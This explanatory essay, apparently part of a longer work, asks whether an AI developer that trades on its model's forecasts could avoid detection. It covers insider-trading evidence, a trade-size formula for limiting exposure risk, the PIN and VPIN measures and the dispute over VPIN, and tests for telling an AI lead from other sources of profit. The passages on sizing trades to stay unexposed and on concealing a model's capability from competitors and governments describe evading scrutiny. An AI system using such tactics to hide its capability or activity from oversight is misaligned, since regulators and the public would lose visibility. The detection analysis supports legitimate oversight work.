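In 2014, a US appeals court narrowed insider trading law in a way that mainly helped people who had received their information second-hand. Their trading volume then rose by 31% of its standard deviation. While Preet Bharara, who was known for pursuing insider trading, was the chief federal prosecutor in Manhattan, a normalised measure of insiders' share of trading in his district fell by 67%. Insiders there also became choosier, acting on more valuable tips. The timing of trades changed in the predicted direction in both cases, but the change was statistically significant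 only after the court ruling.

These results come only from people who got caught, and more careful insiders may have escaped. Kacperczyk and Pagnotta argue that this makes their figures an underestimate, because people who ignore legal risk are the most likely to end up in the data. Many of those caught were conspicuous. *Becker Meets Kyle* (Kacperczyk and Pagnotta, 2019), an earlier version with fewer cases, found that insiders' trades made up nearly 10% of a share's volume, and 30% of its options volume, on the days they traded. About a fifth of the insiders did not try to split their trades.

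A developer that trades lawfully on its AI's forecasts does not risk a fine for insider dealing, but exposure could still end its profits. Suppose that the chance of exposure is proportional to the size of each trade, and that k is the expected cost of exposure from a full-size trade, divided by the profit on that trade. Subtracting this cost from the profit formula gives a new best size, as a fraction of the old one:

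f = (1 − k/3)²

The value of k is 1 if the developer makes 200 full-size trades a day, earns $7 billion a year, expects to be exposed about once a year and would lose a year's profit when that happens. Its best trade size is then 44% of the original, and it keeps 74% of the profit until someone exposes it. Nobody has measured k for an AI trader, so the example shows only that a substantial risk of exposure would justify trading less without making the trading unprofitable.

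### Whether market makers would notice

A market maker that keeps losing to better-informed customers has to charge more or stop trading. Easley, Lopez de Prado and O'Hara (2012), in *Flow Toxicity and Liquidity in a High Frequency World*, set out a simple model of this. News arises on a fraction α of days, and informed traders then send μ orders. Other people send ε buy orders and ε sell orders every day. The probability that the day's first order comes from an informed trader is

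PIN = αμ / (αμ + 2ε)

If good and bad news are equally likely, the gap between the market maker's opening buying and selling prices equals PIN times the difference between the share's value after good news and after bad news.

Suppose news arises on one day in five, informed traders send 100 orders on those days, and other people send 200 orders on each side every day. PIN is then 4.8%. If the share is worth $101 after good news and $99 after bad, the market maker needs a gap of about 10 cents to break even. If an AI finds something to trade on every day, PIN rises to 20% and the gap to 40 cents. All customers pay the wider gap, and anyone whose edge is below 20 cents a share can no longer profit. A market maker that hasn't noticed keeps charging 10 cents and loses money.

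Easley and colleagues also tried to measure this danger as it develops, with an index called **VPIN**. They divide trading into buckets of equal volume, each about one-fiftieth of an average day's trading for S&P 500 futures. For each bucket, they estimate how much of the volume came from eager buyers and how much from eager sellers. If a bucket of 40,000 contracts has 26,000 purchases and 14,000 sales, the imbalance is 12,000, or 30% of the bucket. VPIN is the average imbalance over a run of recent buckets.

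VPIN's developers reported that the index was unusually high in the hours before the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when American share prices plunged and recovered within minutes. They proposed that market makers use the index to manage risk and that regulators use it to decide when to halt trading. They disclosed that they had applied for a patent on it and had a financial interest in it.

Andersen and Bondarenko (2011), in *VPIN and the Flash Crash*, recalculated the index and found that it peaked after the crash. It was high just before the crash, but it had been higher on 26 earlier days since the start of 2008, about once a month. The original method labels all of a minute's volume as buying if the price rose and as selling if it fell. When trading is heavy, each bucket covers fewer minutes, so purchases and sales have less chance to cancel out and VPIN rises automatically.

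VPIN's creators, Easley, López de Prado and O'Hara, rejected this criticism in *VPIN and the Flash Crash* (2014). They wrote that their critics had attacked "a methodology we do not advocate" and that independent research supported them. Andersen and Bondarenko replied in *Reflecting on the VPIN Dispute* (2013) that they had tested the newer method too, and that some of the supporting research came from a laboratory López de Prado was affiliated with. They found that VPIN did not improve forecasts of volatility once they took current volume and volatility into account. When they used an accurate record of who was buying and selling, the original results reversed. In a follow-up, *Assessing Measures of Toxic Order Flow and Early Warning Signals*, they concluded that VPIN predicts volatility only because volatility raises the index.

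The critics have the better case. Volatile periods tend to continue, so a useful warning has to add to what traders can already see from current volatility. Even an accurate version of VPIN would be poor at detecting an AI lead, because it combines everyone's orders, and an AI that bought some shares while selling others would leave little imbalance in index futures.

A dealer's own records would be more useful, because in currency and bond markets a dealer often knows its customer and can check where the price went after each trade. If a customer is right on 60% of 225 equal-sized trades, the z-score is 3, which is strong evidence against luck for a single customer. The dealer could then offer that customer worse prices. On an exchange, where orders are anonymous, a market maker may learn only that its total losses have risen.

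Others may try to copy the trades. According to Yan and colleagues, Yang and Zhu (2020) modeled "back-runners", who detect part of an informed trader's past orders and trade on what they learn. In their model, the more back-runners detect, the more likely the informed trader is to add random orders, as in the disclosure model.

Ethan Mollick suggested in 2024 that traders would be the first to know about a superhuman AI, and they probably would be the first to notice its effects. Trading firms calculate their profits every day, so they could see unusual losses long before the public saw a list of the AI's holdings. But a firm would have to consider a faster competitor, a fault in its own models or a bad month before it suspected a new kind of AI. Much of the loss would also fall on noise traders, who may never find out that they sold too cheaply.

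### Telling an AI lead from other causes of high profits

Someone who notices abnormal profits has at least five explanations to rule out before considering an unusually good forecaster:

| Explanation | Typical signs | Evidence that would favour an AI lead |
|---|---|---|
| Luck | A good record that stops once someone starts watching | Equally good results on new trades |
| Inside information | A few well-timed trades before announcements, and links to people who knew | Similar success in companies and markets where the trader has no contacts |
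| Speed | Profits within seconds, often against outdated orders | Trades that would still have paid if made minutes or hours later |
| Manipulation | Orders that push a price towards a level that benefits a larger position elsewhere | Profits on days when the trader's own orders barely moved prices |
| Hidden risk | Steady small gains and a rare, very large loss | Positions that would survive a crash, and good results during one |

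The test for luck works well because it doesn't require a theory of how the trader makes money. Out of a million unskilled accounts, about 1,350 would reach a z-score of 3 by chance, and only about two of those would reach it again on their later trades.

The test for inside information is less conclusive, because success in unrelated markets would show that the AI can forecast, but not that customers' confidential documents had never reached its trading models.

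Passing all five tests would still not show that the trader was an advanced AI, because ordinary skill, including that of people who use conventional machine learning, could also explain the results. Market data might offer some hints. An AI lead could produce good results in many unrelated markets at once, without a long period of building expertise, and its results might improve abruptly whenever the developer finished a new model. But a large trading firm that hired several good teams in the same year could look much the same.

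The owner's name would be more informative than the trades. Suppose that one in 1,000 accounts with exceptional records runs on an AI far ahead of its rivals, and that the observed pattern of trades is ten times as likely from such an AI as from ordinary skill. The chance that the account runs on such an AI is then only about 1%. If investigators find that the account belongs to a leading AI developer, they might start from a chance of one in five, and the same pattern would raise it to about 71%. The starting figures are invented, but they show why an AI developer whose account was traced would find it hard to avoid suspicion of having a better AI.

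Medallion is the best evidence that a trader can be famous without revealing its method. Outsiders still cannot reproduce its returns after the SEC's examination and the Senate's investigation. Jane Street's own lawsuit, however, revealed where it was making money in India.

But Renaissance has never had to hide that it uses mathematics and computers, and most people accept that this explains its success. An AI developer could likewise keep the details of its model secret while everyone knew it was trading successfully. The developer would find it much harder to hide that the model was unusually capable, because competitors and governments could act on that suspicion without knowing how the model worked.
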